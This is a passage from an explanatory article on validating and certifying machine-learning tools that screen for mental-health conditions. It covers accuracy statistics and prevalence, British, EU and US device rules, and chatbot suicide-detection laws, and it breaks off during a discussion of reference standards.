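# Clinical validation and certification of machine-learning tools that screen for mental-health conditions

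## What a screening classifier does and who must approve it

A screening classifier is software that sorts people, or what they write or say, into likely and unlikely cases of a condition so that a clinician can assess the likely ones. In mental health, the condition may be depression, suicidal thoughts or autism, and the input may be questionnaire answers, recorded speech, behaviour on video or free text such as a referral message. Developers usually build such a tool with machine learning, giving a program many examples with known answers and adjusting it until its output closely matches those answers. Clinical validation tests whether the output still matches the answers for other people, in the setting where a service wants to use the tool. Certification, which a tool can have without validation and vice versa, is legal permission to sell it for a medical purpose.

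### Screening, triage, diagnosis and monitoring

The UK government's guide *NHS screening explained* describes screening as finding apparently healthy people who may have an increased chance of a condition. It compares the test to a sieve. Most people pass through, and those left in the sieve are offered further tests. Some of them will not have the condition (false positives), and some who passed through will have it (false negatives). Diagnosis comes later, when a clinician establishes whether a particular person has the condition.

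The UK National Screening Committee's *Explaining targeted screening* (2026) distinguishes screening from ordinary clinical care by who initiates it. A screening programme works from a list and regularly invites people who have no symptoms and do not think they are ill. Clinical care starts when a person seeks help for a concern or a clinician notices a risk. Many products that their makers call screeners are clinical care under this distinction. Some do triage, which means sorting people who have already asked for help by urgency or by the kind of service they need. Others do monitoring, which means repeatedly measuring someone already under care.

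One product can have more than one of these uses. Limbic Access is a chatbot that takes referrals for NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression. It collects symptoms and questionnaire scores, and suggests "problem descriptors", the programme's labels for what is wrong with a person. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether the NHS should pay for treatments and technologies. Its *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) considered the chatbot only as a tool for gathering information. It excluded the suggested labels because the programme's manual reserves labelling for a full assessment led by a clinician.

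American usage is looser, and a device classed as a "diagnostic" may not diagnose anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, prepared a briefing for its advisers titled *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). It uses "diagnostics" for any device that contributes to the assessment, evaluation, monitoring or diagnosis of a patient.

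### How input becomes a flag

The PHQ-9 is a familiar screening tool that uses no AI. It is a questionnaire on which people rate how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled them, each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27, with mild depression starting at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. A clinic that follows up everyone who scores 10 or more has set a threshold of 10. Anyone can check the score by adding up the ratings.

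A machine-learning classifier replaces the addition with a formula learned from data. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses recorded phone calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers. One part of the model takes in the raw audio of the member's voice. Another takes in a transcript of the conversation, so the tool is partly a text classifier. A weighted sum of the two outputs gives a predicted score on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its last question, on suicidal or self-injurious thoughts. The case managers had read the questionnaire aloud during these calls, so the team masked that part of each recording to keep the answers out of the model's input. On 671 calls held back from development, the predicted score was off by about 4 points on average,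 nearly the width of a severity band.

The score becomes a flag only when someone chooses a threshold, and every threshold produces some errors. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, which pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants in total, gives an average PHQ-9 score of 13 for people with major depression and 4 for everyone else. Scores vary widely around both averages, so the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more people with depression but also flags more people without it, and raising it does the reverse. Which error is worse depends on what happens to people after they are flagged, so improving the formula does not settle that question.

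### Accuracy, and why it depends on who takes the test

To score a classifier, researchers compare its flags with a reference standard, the best available way to determine who has the condition. This term has been replacing "gold standard" because the standards themselves are open to doubt, according to the article *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*. For depression, researchers usually use a structured interview. Kintsugi, an American company, compared its analysis of 20 seconds of speech with the SCID-5, a clinician interview. Karlin and colleagues compared theirs with a questionnaire, a weaker test because the questionnaire is itself only a screener.

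Four proportions come out of such a comparison:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it.

Companies tend to advertise sensitivity and specificity, but a clinician with a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. That depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the condition. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites pooled estimates of 85% for both the sensitivity and specificity of the PHQ-9 at a threshold of 10. Among 1,000 people in a clinic where 10% have the condition, a tool with those figures would be expected to flag 220,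 of whom 85 (39%) have it. Among 1,000 people in a general population where 2% have the condition, it would be expected to flag 164, of whom 17 (10%) have it.

| | Clinic, 10% prevalence | General population, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| True positives | 85 | 17 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 3 |
| False positives | 135 | 147 |
| Positive predictive value | 39% | 10% |
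| Negative predictive value | 98% | 99.6% |

Both columns describe the same tool, but the general population has more healthy people for it to flag by mistake and fewer real cases for it to find. In the clinic, it flags 15% of 900 healthy people, which produces 135 false alarms alongside 85 detected cases. In the general population, it flags 15% of 980 healthy people, which produces 147 false alarms alongside 17 detected cases.

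The same result can be calculated from odds. A flag multiplies a person's odds of having the condition by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, here 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. In the clinic, odds of 1 to 9 become about 0.63 to 1, a probability of 39%. In the general population, odds of 1 to 49 become about 0.12 to 1, or 10%. Specificity would have to rise from 85% to about 97%, with no loss of sensitivity, for a flag in the general population to indicate the same 39% probability.

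The same tool can therefore suit a clinic and fail in the general population. Clinic staff would carry out fewer than three follow-up interviews for each case they found, all with patients who had already sought help. Screening the general population would require nearly ten interviews per case, mostly with people who had not sought help and were worried needlessly by the flag. The high negative predictive value offers little reassurance, because 98% of that population did not have the condition to begin with.

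The table is also idealised. A classifier's accuracy can shift with the mix of mild and severe cases, which differs between a general population and a clinic, although *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test.

The effect is most severe in suicide prediction. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found positive likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, better than the tool in the table. They then calculated how often a flag would be correct over one year if the ratio were 10. For suicide in the general population (prevalence 0.01%), one flag in a thousand would be correct. For suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm (2%), 17% of flags would be correct, and for repeat self-harm in that same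 group (16%), 66% would be. The length of the prediction period also matters. Among people leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks, when a warning would be most useful.

Because cases are scarce, researchers often assemble a sample that is half cases and half healthy controls. In such a sample, the tool from the table would have a positive predictive value of 85%, and a reader might mistake that figure for its performance in a clinic, where a smaller share of people have the condition.

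### Ranking, calibration and validation

Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how a model will perform in a particular service, which has to choose one. In the cohort studies of self-harm that Spittal and colleagues pooled, the AUROC was 0.80, but sensitivity at the thresholds those studies used was 46%, so the algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves.

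Calibration also matters for tools that report a risk. If a tool gives a group of people a 30% risk of depression, about 30% of them should turn out to have it. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its AUROC was 0.81, but it overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk was above about 20%. A service that used a model with this flaw to reserve appointments for people above a certain risk would misjudge how many such people there were.

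All these figures depend on whose data were used to calculate them. A model nearly always performs better on the data used to build it than on new data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by repeatedly building a model on samples of different sizes from one large trial. The AUROC was 0.815 with all the data, but in small samples it ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, partly because the model fitted ten predictors of pure noise that the team had deliberately included.

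Internal validation corrects for some of the overestimate of a model's performance by testing it on held-back or resampled data from the same source. External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on people from other places, times or services. The 671 held-back calls in the study by Karlin and colleagues came from a random split of one health plan's recordings, so the AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83 is an internal result. The company that built the model ran the analysis.

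A screening model's external validation results can depend on the questionnaire it is tested against. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (2026) reports on a depression voice model that researchers applied to pregnant women without retraining. On the same recordings, its AUROC was 0.645 against a questionnaire made for pregnancy and new motherhood, and 0.510, close to chance, against the PHQ-8.

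Collins and colleagues object to calling any model "validated" just because it has been through a validation study. The word does not indicate how well the model performed, and readers wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use.

### Four decisions, four kinds of body

Approval consists of four separate decisions: whether a company may sell the tool, whether anyone should screen this population for this condition, whether the tool is worth its cost, and whether a particular hospital or service will use it.

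**Permission to sell** comes from a regulator or a certifying body. In the United States, that is the FDA. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the regulator, and independent organisations certify all but the lowest-risk devices. The EU has a similar arrangement. Whether a tool needs permission depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer says it is for. According to the FDA briefing, most mental-health apps on the market are consumer wellness products that the agency has not reviewed.

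The approval process can be long for companies that do apply. Kintsugi put its voice test through the FDA's process for new types of device. In 2026, after spending $30 million, it announced that it was closing its commercial operations and releasing its core work as open source.

FDA authorisation does not show that a device improves patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a trial, and only three had trials whose main measure was a patient outcome such as survival, serious illness or daily functioning. Over three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and the search may have missed trials that companies never registered or linked to their devices.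 Even so, a buyer should not assume that an authorised device has been tested for its effect on patient outcomes.

**A recommendation to screen** covers a whole programme, of which the product is only one part. The UK National Screening Committee asks whether the benefits outweigh the harms, whether the programme is acceptable and fair, whether there is a workable way to find and invite people, and whether the cost is reasonable. A very accurate classifier could fail all of these tests if the people it flagged waited a year for an assessment. Spittal and colleagues judged that the suicide algorithms fully met one of 12 screening principles and partly met another.

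A health-technology assessor, which in England is NICE, **judges the tool's value**. It compares the tool with what services already do and asks what the NHS gets for the money. NICE and the MHRA assess different things, but they now run a joint project on digital mental health. According to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, the project will produce a British standard for the main clinical studies of such tools, due in early 2027. If companies follow it, one study might serve both bodies better than it does now.

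**Local adoption** is up to the hospital or service, which has to fit the tool to its own patients, computer systems and staff.

These decisions need not come in that order. The chatbot Limbic Access is certified in Britain as a class IIa device, which is a lower-to-middle risk class, and about 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services were already using it when NICE reported in July 2025. NICE still found the clinical evidence limited. It allowed use for three years while the company gathers more evidence, but only once the chatbot has the necessary approvals, including one under NHS England's criteria for digital technology. Services must also have their own arrangements for authorising and monitoring it and for protecting patients' data. The screening committee was not involved, because people who refer themselves for therapy are already seeking help. NICE will review its recommendation after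 the three years and may change it, so it advises services to take this into account when negotiating the length of a contract.

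## Deciding whether a tool is a medical device

A company needs a regulator's permission to sell a screening classifier only if the law treats it as a medical device. Regulators use the term "software as a medical device" for a program that is a device by itself rather than part of a machine. Under British, EU and American law, whether a program is a device depends first on its intended purpose, then on what it does with people's data and, in the US, on who reads the result. The same product can be a device under one country's law and not under another's, and a company can change its product's status by adding a feature or rewording an advert.

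### The British test

The MHRA has guidance specifically for mental-health software, last revised in July 2026. Under this guidance, a product must have both a medical purpose and high functionality to count as software as a medical device.

A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task directed at a clinical condition or symptom. Clinical tasks include screening, triage, risk assessment, scoring, prediction and tracking. The condition or symptom must be at a level that a clinician could diagnose or would consider relevant. An app that tracks anxiety levels therefore has a medical purpose, but one that tracks athletes' mental performance does not, because mental performance is not a clinical condition or symptom.

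The MHRA may treat a product as a medical device even if the company calls it a wellbeing app. It also considers the instructions, website, social media and adverts, and it suggests checking what typical users understand and how they use the product in practice. If an app includes the PHQ-9 and lets people carry on using it whatever they score, the MHRA infers that it is meant for people with depression. It infers the same if an NHS service uses or recommends the app. In one MHRA example, a company's website mentions only wellbeing, but its social-media posts suggest that the app reduces the risk of depression, or primary-care staff regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. The company must then either have the app regulated as a device or remove the claims and make sure that professionals stop recommending it. The second option may be hard, since a company has little control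 over what a GP suggests to a patient.

To judge functionality, the MHRA divides a product into functions, such as a questionnaire or a chatbot, and each function into computational tasks.

| Task | What the software does | Functionality |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stores information without changing it | Low |
| B | Passes information on without changing or prioritising it | Low |
| C | Shows fixed content that the user picks, like a chapter of a book | Low |
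| D | Makes a calculation that the user can easily verify | Low |
| E | Gives an interactive or personalised output | High |
| F | Makes a calculation that the user cannot easily verify | High |
| G | Processes information with AI | High |

A function that performs only tasks A to D is not a device, even if it has a medical purpose, although the law may still cover it as a component of or accessory to another device. A function that performs any task from E to G counts as high. Machine-learning classifiers always count as high because they perform task G.

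Under Task D, a simple questionnaire can avoid being classed as a medical device if the company meets six conditions set by the MHRA. The company must tell users what the tool is for and what its limits are, how it was developed and validated, and how it works, in terms they can understand. It must present the result so that users can check it, and direct them to further information. It must also have run user studies showing that a typical user understands all this and can reliably spot and check a wrong score without any aid, even a calculator. The participants must resemble the intended users, including any with disabilities or limited English, and the test conditions must resemble real use, so a form for a busy clinic needs to be tested under time pressure.

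The PHQ-9 can meet these conditions. In the MHRA's worked example, the screen shows the nine answers, the points for each, the sum written out (1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 12) and a table that puts 12 in the moderate band. A graph of someone's totals over several weeks can also meet them, but not if it puts a red flag on scores that are an unusually large number of standard deviations above the person's average.

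These conditions require makers to be open about validation but don't require them to validate the tool. The MHRA's example of an acceptable quiz includes a notice to users that the maker has not specifically validated it. The PHQ-9 has decades of research behind it, but a company could in principle use the same exemption for a poor questionnaire if it described the questionnaire honestly and users could add up the score.

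Most screening classifiers are not excluded in this way. The MHRA classes as high-functionality an AI questionnaire that reports the likelihood of various conditions to a clinician, and a symptom checker that gives the public a ranked list of possible conditions. It classes a forum where users post messages and reply to one another as low-functionality, but the functionality is high if an algorithm rates the risk in every post, publishes the low-risk ones automatically and holds the rest for a human coach. Nobody checks the posts published automatically, so a coach would not notice a suicidal message that the algorithm had rated as low-risk.

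Involving a person does not necessarily change the answer. In another example, an algorithm reads users' answers during an online course and gives a coach a list of high-risk users. The MHRA still does not consider the output easily verifiable, because the coach has too many users to check every result.

### Decisive information and Rule 11

If a tool is a medical device, its risk class determines who certifies it. In Great Britain, makers of a class I device can certify it themselves and register it with the MHRA, but an independent certifier, called an approved body, must certify devices in class IIa and above.

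British law still follows an older EU directive, under which most mental-health software is class I unless it allows "direct diagnosis". According to the MHRA, software does that if it makes the diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for one, or if the company claims it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic work. For software used by the public, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough.

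The MHRA gives an example of a tool that provides decisive information. It gathers details from patients, summarises them using complex algorithms or AI, and reports the probability of different conditions. Clinicians rely on those probabilities to make a provisional diagnosis, triage patients and choose a treatment pathway, so they spend less time with each patient. This tool belongs in class IIa. Before selling it as class I, a company must obtain evidence that clinicians do not rely on it in this way, and it must keep monitoring the tool's use afterwards. The MHRA suggests that the software could require clinicians to record what else they considered and could flag cases where they overruled it.

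This is awkward for some companies, because triage tools are usually sold as a way to save assessment time, and a clinician who spends less time assessing patients probably relies on the tool more.

The EU's current Medical Device Regulation has a stricter rule for software, Rule 11. Software that provides information used to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is class IIa. It rises to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. All other software is class I, apart from some that monitors the body. A score counts as information used in a decision even if it is only one of many facts the clinician considers. The MHRA concludes that almost all mental-health software that counts as a device will be at least class IIa in the EU.

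A tool that estimates suicide risk could be placed in a higher class. If a falsely reassuring score leads a service to discharge someone who then dies, the decision had the kind of impact that Rule 11 reserves for class III. The rule already assumes that a person decides, so a company's argument that a clinician makes the decision and the score is one input among many does not seem strong.

The exemption for easily verifiable calculations is also missing from EU law. It comes from British guidance, so a company that wants the EU's CE mark cannot use it. The test in EU guidance is whether the software does anything with data beyond storage, archiving, communication or simple search, and adding up nine answers arguably goes beyond these.

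The rules also differ within the UK, because Northern Ireland applies the EU regulation. Many app stores treat the UK as a single market, so the MHRA tells makers of medical devices sold through those stores to comply with both sets of rules. An exemption that applies only in Great Britain may not help them much.

### American decision-support rules

American law defines a device broadly, as a product intended for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, and then excludes some software. The two most relevant exclusions, both in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, cover software that supports health professionals' decisions and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA published new guidance on both on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction to the decision-support guidance later that month. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies which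 products the agency intends to pursue.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria in the law. Software escapes the device definition only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type test, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
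3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

**Free text** can meet the first two criteria. The FDA does not discuss free text as a category, but it counts symptoms and discharge summaries as medical information. However, one of the agency's examples of a device is software that analyses the sound of users coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection. By that logic, a depression tool that analyses voice recordings fails the first criterion.

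Diary entries are harder to classify. The information's relevance to patient care must be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed literature or guidelines. An entry about sleeping badly would qualify, since poor sleep is a recognised symptom of depression, but a pattern of word choice that only the model has detected might not.

**Risk scores** can fail the third criterion because the FDA holds that software giving a specific diagnostic output or directive does more than support a professional. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a score for future cardiovascular events based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same score would need review if it predicted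 an event in the next 24 hours, or if it also used genetic data with no established relevance.

None of the FDA's risk-score examples concerns mental health. By analogy, a one-year risk of relapse calculated from ordinary clinical records might escape review. A warning that a patient may attempt suicide tonight almost certainly would not, because the FDA regulates alerts about life-threatening conditions that call for urgent decisions. The agency has not said how far in the future a predicted event must be for the tool to escape review, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, an article on an FDA law blog.

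The fourth criterion is probably the biggest obstacle for a machine-learning text classifier. The FDA recommends giving the clinician a plain-language account of how the algorithm was built and validated, a description of the data, the results of clinical studies, and the patient information relevant to the recommendation. In one FDA example, a tool trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is a device because the clinician cannot see which variables led to the suggestion or whether the developers kept their training and validation data separate. Another example, a tool that ranks authorised treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, is also a device because it does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The developers of a neural network that analyses 40 diary entries would have to explain its output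 to at least the same standard, and they may not know which phrases affected it.

When software meets this criterion, the company has to show clinicians its validation results, but no regulator checks them before the product goes on sale. That leaves clinicians to review the results themselves.

**Software that advises patients** or caregivers does not qualify for this exclusion. It is a device even if it explains its reasoning to them. However, under other policies, the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some of this software. The agency's web page *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* extends this enforcement discretion to low-risk software that helps people manage a condition without suggesting specific treatments. In 2025, the FDA gave its advisers the example of software that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety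 rises.

Some symptom checkers also fall under enforcement discretion, although the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the boundary between them and regulated patient software as unresolved. The FDA had planned to revise the relevant policy, *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), during the 2026 financial year, but the 2022 version was still current in September. A symptom checker could therefore be a device in Britain but go unregulated in practice in the United States.

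### What changed from the 2022 version

Gonzalez and Newberger report that a sentence in the FDA's previous decision-support guidance, from 2022, placed software outside the third criterion if it indicated that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease or gave a risk score for one. That description fits nearly every screening classifier. The FDA has since deleted the sentence, but it did not say that such software now meets the criterion. It listed some risk scores as candidates for enforcement discretion, which it can later withdraw.

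In the 2022 version, the FDA also expected software to offer a list of options. Covington notes that this was hard to apply where only one option made clinical sense, and that the new version does not define when that is the case. The FDA moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect. It also relaxed its disclosure expectations, and now asks companies for a summary at a suitable level of detail and warns against overloading the clinician.

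The revision changes more for screening classifiers than for decision-support software in general, where Covington seems right that it is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Under the 2022 wording, a tool that told a doctor "this patient may have depression" was a device, with little room for argument. A company can now argue for enforcement discretion if it can also satisfy the fourth criterion. The FDA made the change without asking for public comment. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, presented the new guidance as promoting innovation in AI, but the document mentions AI only in passing.

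### General wellness products

The lifestyle exclusion has its own guidance, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version. The agency does not intend to examine low-risk products that are only for general wellness. To judge risk, it asks whether a product is invasive or implanted, and whether it uses an intervention or technology that could endanger people without specific controls. Its examples of products that are too risky include sunlamps, lasers, implants and brain stimulation, which are all physically hazardous, unlike an app that wrongly tells someone they are fine.

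Whether mental-health software is treated as a medical device therefore depends almost entirely on the company's claims. A company may say that its product helps people manage stress, or that tracking sleep, work and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". It cannot say that the product treats an anxiety disorder or that a game diagnoses autism. Elsewhere, the guidance excludes products that refer to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the permitted claim about anxiety.

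A wellness product may tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful. The notice must not name a condition, describe the result as abnormal, use a clinical threshold or recommend treatment, and the product must not provide ongoing alerts to manage a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will learn that they should seek medical advice but not why.

Under this rule, whether a classifier that reads diaries is a device can depend on how its output is worded. An app that says "Your entries suggest depression" is a device, but one that says "You might find it helpful to talk to a professional" may not be, even if the same model with the same threshold triggers both messages. The app could still be a device with the softer wording, because the FDA can infer intended use from a product's design and distribution. But the agency has said that it does not intend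 to look for such cases. It also states that falling under the wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

### One app under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells an app with a PHQ-9 form. Users answer the nine questions, and the app shows the total and the severity band. A year later, the company adds a classifier that reads users' diary entries and reports whether they are likely to have depression.

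| | PHQ-9 form | Diary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Not a device if it meets all six conditions for an easily verifiable calculation | A device, and class IIa if it gives the public an indicative diagnosis or clinicians decisive information |
| EU | Probably a device, and then at least class IIa | A device, at least class IIa |
| United States | Outside the definition, or a device that the FDA probably leaves alone | A device if it reports to users. If it reports to clinicians, a device unless it meets all four criteria, with some room for enforcement discretion |

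In Great Britain, both versions have a medical purpose because both screen for depression. The diary feature changes the computation from an easily verifiable sum to AI. The company can have the classifier regulated as a separate module and leave the form unregulated, as long as it has evidence that the parts work safely together.

In the EU, the form is harder to classify. It would fall outside the regulation if it only displayed the questions and stored the answers, but calculating a total probably brings it in. Because people use that total in diagnosis, Rule 11 would then put the form in class IIa, which seems strict for a sum that a patient could do on paper.

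In the United States, the answer depends on who sees the result. A clinician who receives the PHQ-9 total can look at the nine answers and add them up again, which easily satisfies the fourth criterion. If a patient receives the total, the software may meet the device definition, but a form that suggests no treatment poses little risk and resembles the self-management tools that the FDA chooses not to regulate. The diary classifier cannot be a wellness product while it names depression. If it reports only to clinicians, the company can argue that it is not a device, which it could not have done under the 2022 guidance, but the company must still explain each result well enough for a clinician to judge it.

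If the company removed the word "depression" and renamed the feature "mood insights", the feature might pass as a wellness product in the United States. In Great Britain, the PHQ-9 form in the same app would still suggest that the product is for people with clinical symptoms, so the classifier would probably remain a medical device.

None of these outcomes depends on the classifier's accuracy. A tool that performs no better than chance gets the same regulatory classification as an excellent one, and a company that stays outside device law does not have to test how accurate its tool is.

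### Chatbots that look for suicidal messages

General-purpose and companion chatbots now do something very close to screening. Developers build in systems that look for signs of suicidal thinking in what people type and respond with a crisis line or a more careful reply. This is computationally similar to the forum algorithm that the MHRA considers high functionality, and the agency puts AI companions in the same category. Most of these products fall outside device law because of their purpose. Companies sell them for conversation or general help and treat the detection as a safety feature.

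That position is open to challenge because the MHRA lists risk assessment and flagging among clinical tasks, suicidal thoughts are a clinical symptom, and British regulators can look at how people actually use a product. In the United States, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. It does not explain which functions count as devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It proposes grading risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be, which helps only once someone has decided that the product is a device. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's earlier discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed several years later.

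Developers have published some information about their detection systems, but little that would let an outsider judge the systems' accuracy. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. On a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, it rated 91% of a new model's replies as meeting its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. In December 2025, Anthropic described a separate classifier that scans conversations with its chatbot Claude and displays a banner with crisis resources when it finds signs of risk. The percentages that Anthropic gave also concern the chatbot's replies and do not measure the classifier's sensitivity.

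The distinction matters because the condition is rare in this population. Among a million users, 0.15%, or 1,500, would be in the group that OpenAI described. A hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also flag 9,985 other people, so only 12% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI produced the 0.15% figure with its own detection methods, so any error in those methods carries over into the estimate.

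State laws have begun to require chatbot operators to detect suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish details of the protocol on its website. From July 2027, it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued and what protocols it uses to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services.

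Neither law requires proof of accuracy. California requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it sets no minimum sensitivity and does not require an independent test. The annual count of referrals doesn't measure accuracy either. If two chatbots each made 10,000 referrals, their operators would report the same number even if 9,000 of the first chatbot's referrals went to people in real danger and only 1,000 of the second's did. The count also doesn't include the people each chatbot missed.

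### How strict the rules should be

The main argument for light regulation is that many people get no help. In its questions for a November 2025 advisory meeting, the FDA (2025) described a mental-health crisis with too few providers and suggested that new devices could help fill the gap. In its briefing for the same meeting, the agency reported that 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness. If a review costs millions of dollars and takes years, some useful tools will never reach the people who need them.

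Business groups add that uncertainty drives investors away. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and push development to countries with more suitable rules. The Chamber accepts that the framework could be too strict or too lax, and it supports grading products by risk. The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, including the Chamber's. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports competing views among them.

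Unclear rules can also favour large companies, while a clear exemption at least treats large and small companies alike. Gonzalez and Newberger recall that smaller, more cautious firms would ask the FDA about wearables like those large technology companies were already selling, and would be told that their own products were medical devices.

Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Experts at the November 2025 meeting asked for a clearer framework to separate medical devices from wellness products, according to an account on the legal-commentary site Mondaq. The FDA acknowledges that users may not know the difference, and someone who downloads a mood app has no easy way to tell whether a regulator has reviewed it.

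Much of the case for exempting clinicians' tools rests on the clinician as a safeguard. In its own guidance, the FDA cautions that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions (automation bias), which can lead them to follow bad advice or to do nothing because the software did not prompt them. Failing to act is the more worrying error in screening, because a clinician may question a surprising flag but has none to question when the software misses a case.

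The case for light rules is convincing for a PHQ-9 form, because anyone can check its arithmetic. It is weaker for a text classifier that clinicians use, and weakest for one that members of the public use on their own, because they can neither inspect the model nor recognise what it has missed. In the United States, however, a company selling to clinicians has to explain its method or face review, while a company selling to consumers can often avoid both by wording its claims carefully.

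As an intermediate option, regulators could leave consumer chatbots outside device law but require developers to publish independent measurements of the sensitivity and positive predictive value of their crisis detection. This would cost far less than full device approval and would make products comparable. It would also require agreement on what counts as a true case, which is hard to reach. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether a chatbot's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

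## Choosing what to compare the classifier with

No blood test or scan shows whether someone has depression or autism, so a classifier's developers have to choose a reference standard, and the accuracy figures depend on that choice. A tool with 90% sensitivity finds nine in ten of the people a clinician would diagnose if the standard is a clinician's interview, but nine in ten of the people who score above a cutoff if the standard is a questionnaire.

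### The options, from strongest to weakest

The strongest reference standard is usually the joint judgement of several experienced clinicians who use standardised tests. They can weigh a person's history against what they observe and what relatives report, which no fixed set of questions can do. This is also the most expensive option, because every participant takes up several specialists' time. Specialists still disagree, and researchers measure their agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)*, pairs of psychiatrists reached kappas of 0.64 to 1.00 for most diagnoses, but one pair reached only 0.38 for dysthymia, a milder, long-lasting form of depression. A consensus diagnosis can hide such disagreement, so a careful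 study also records how certain the clinicians were.

Clinicians' everyday diagnoses are a weaker standard. *Navigating young minds*, a Greek study of young people, compared them with diagnoses from a structured interview. Agreement was good for most disorders (kappa 0.65 to 0.83) but only 0.49 for panic disorder, and every disorder was diagnosed more often by the interview than by the clinicians. The comparison can't show whether the clinicians missed cases or the interview counted symptoms that a clinician would have attributed to something else.

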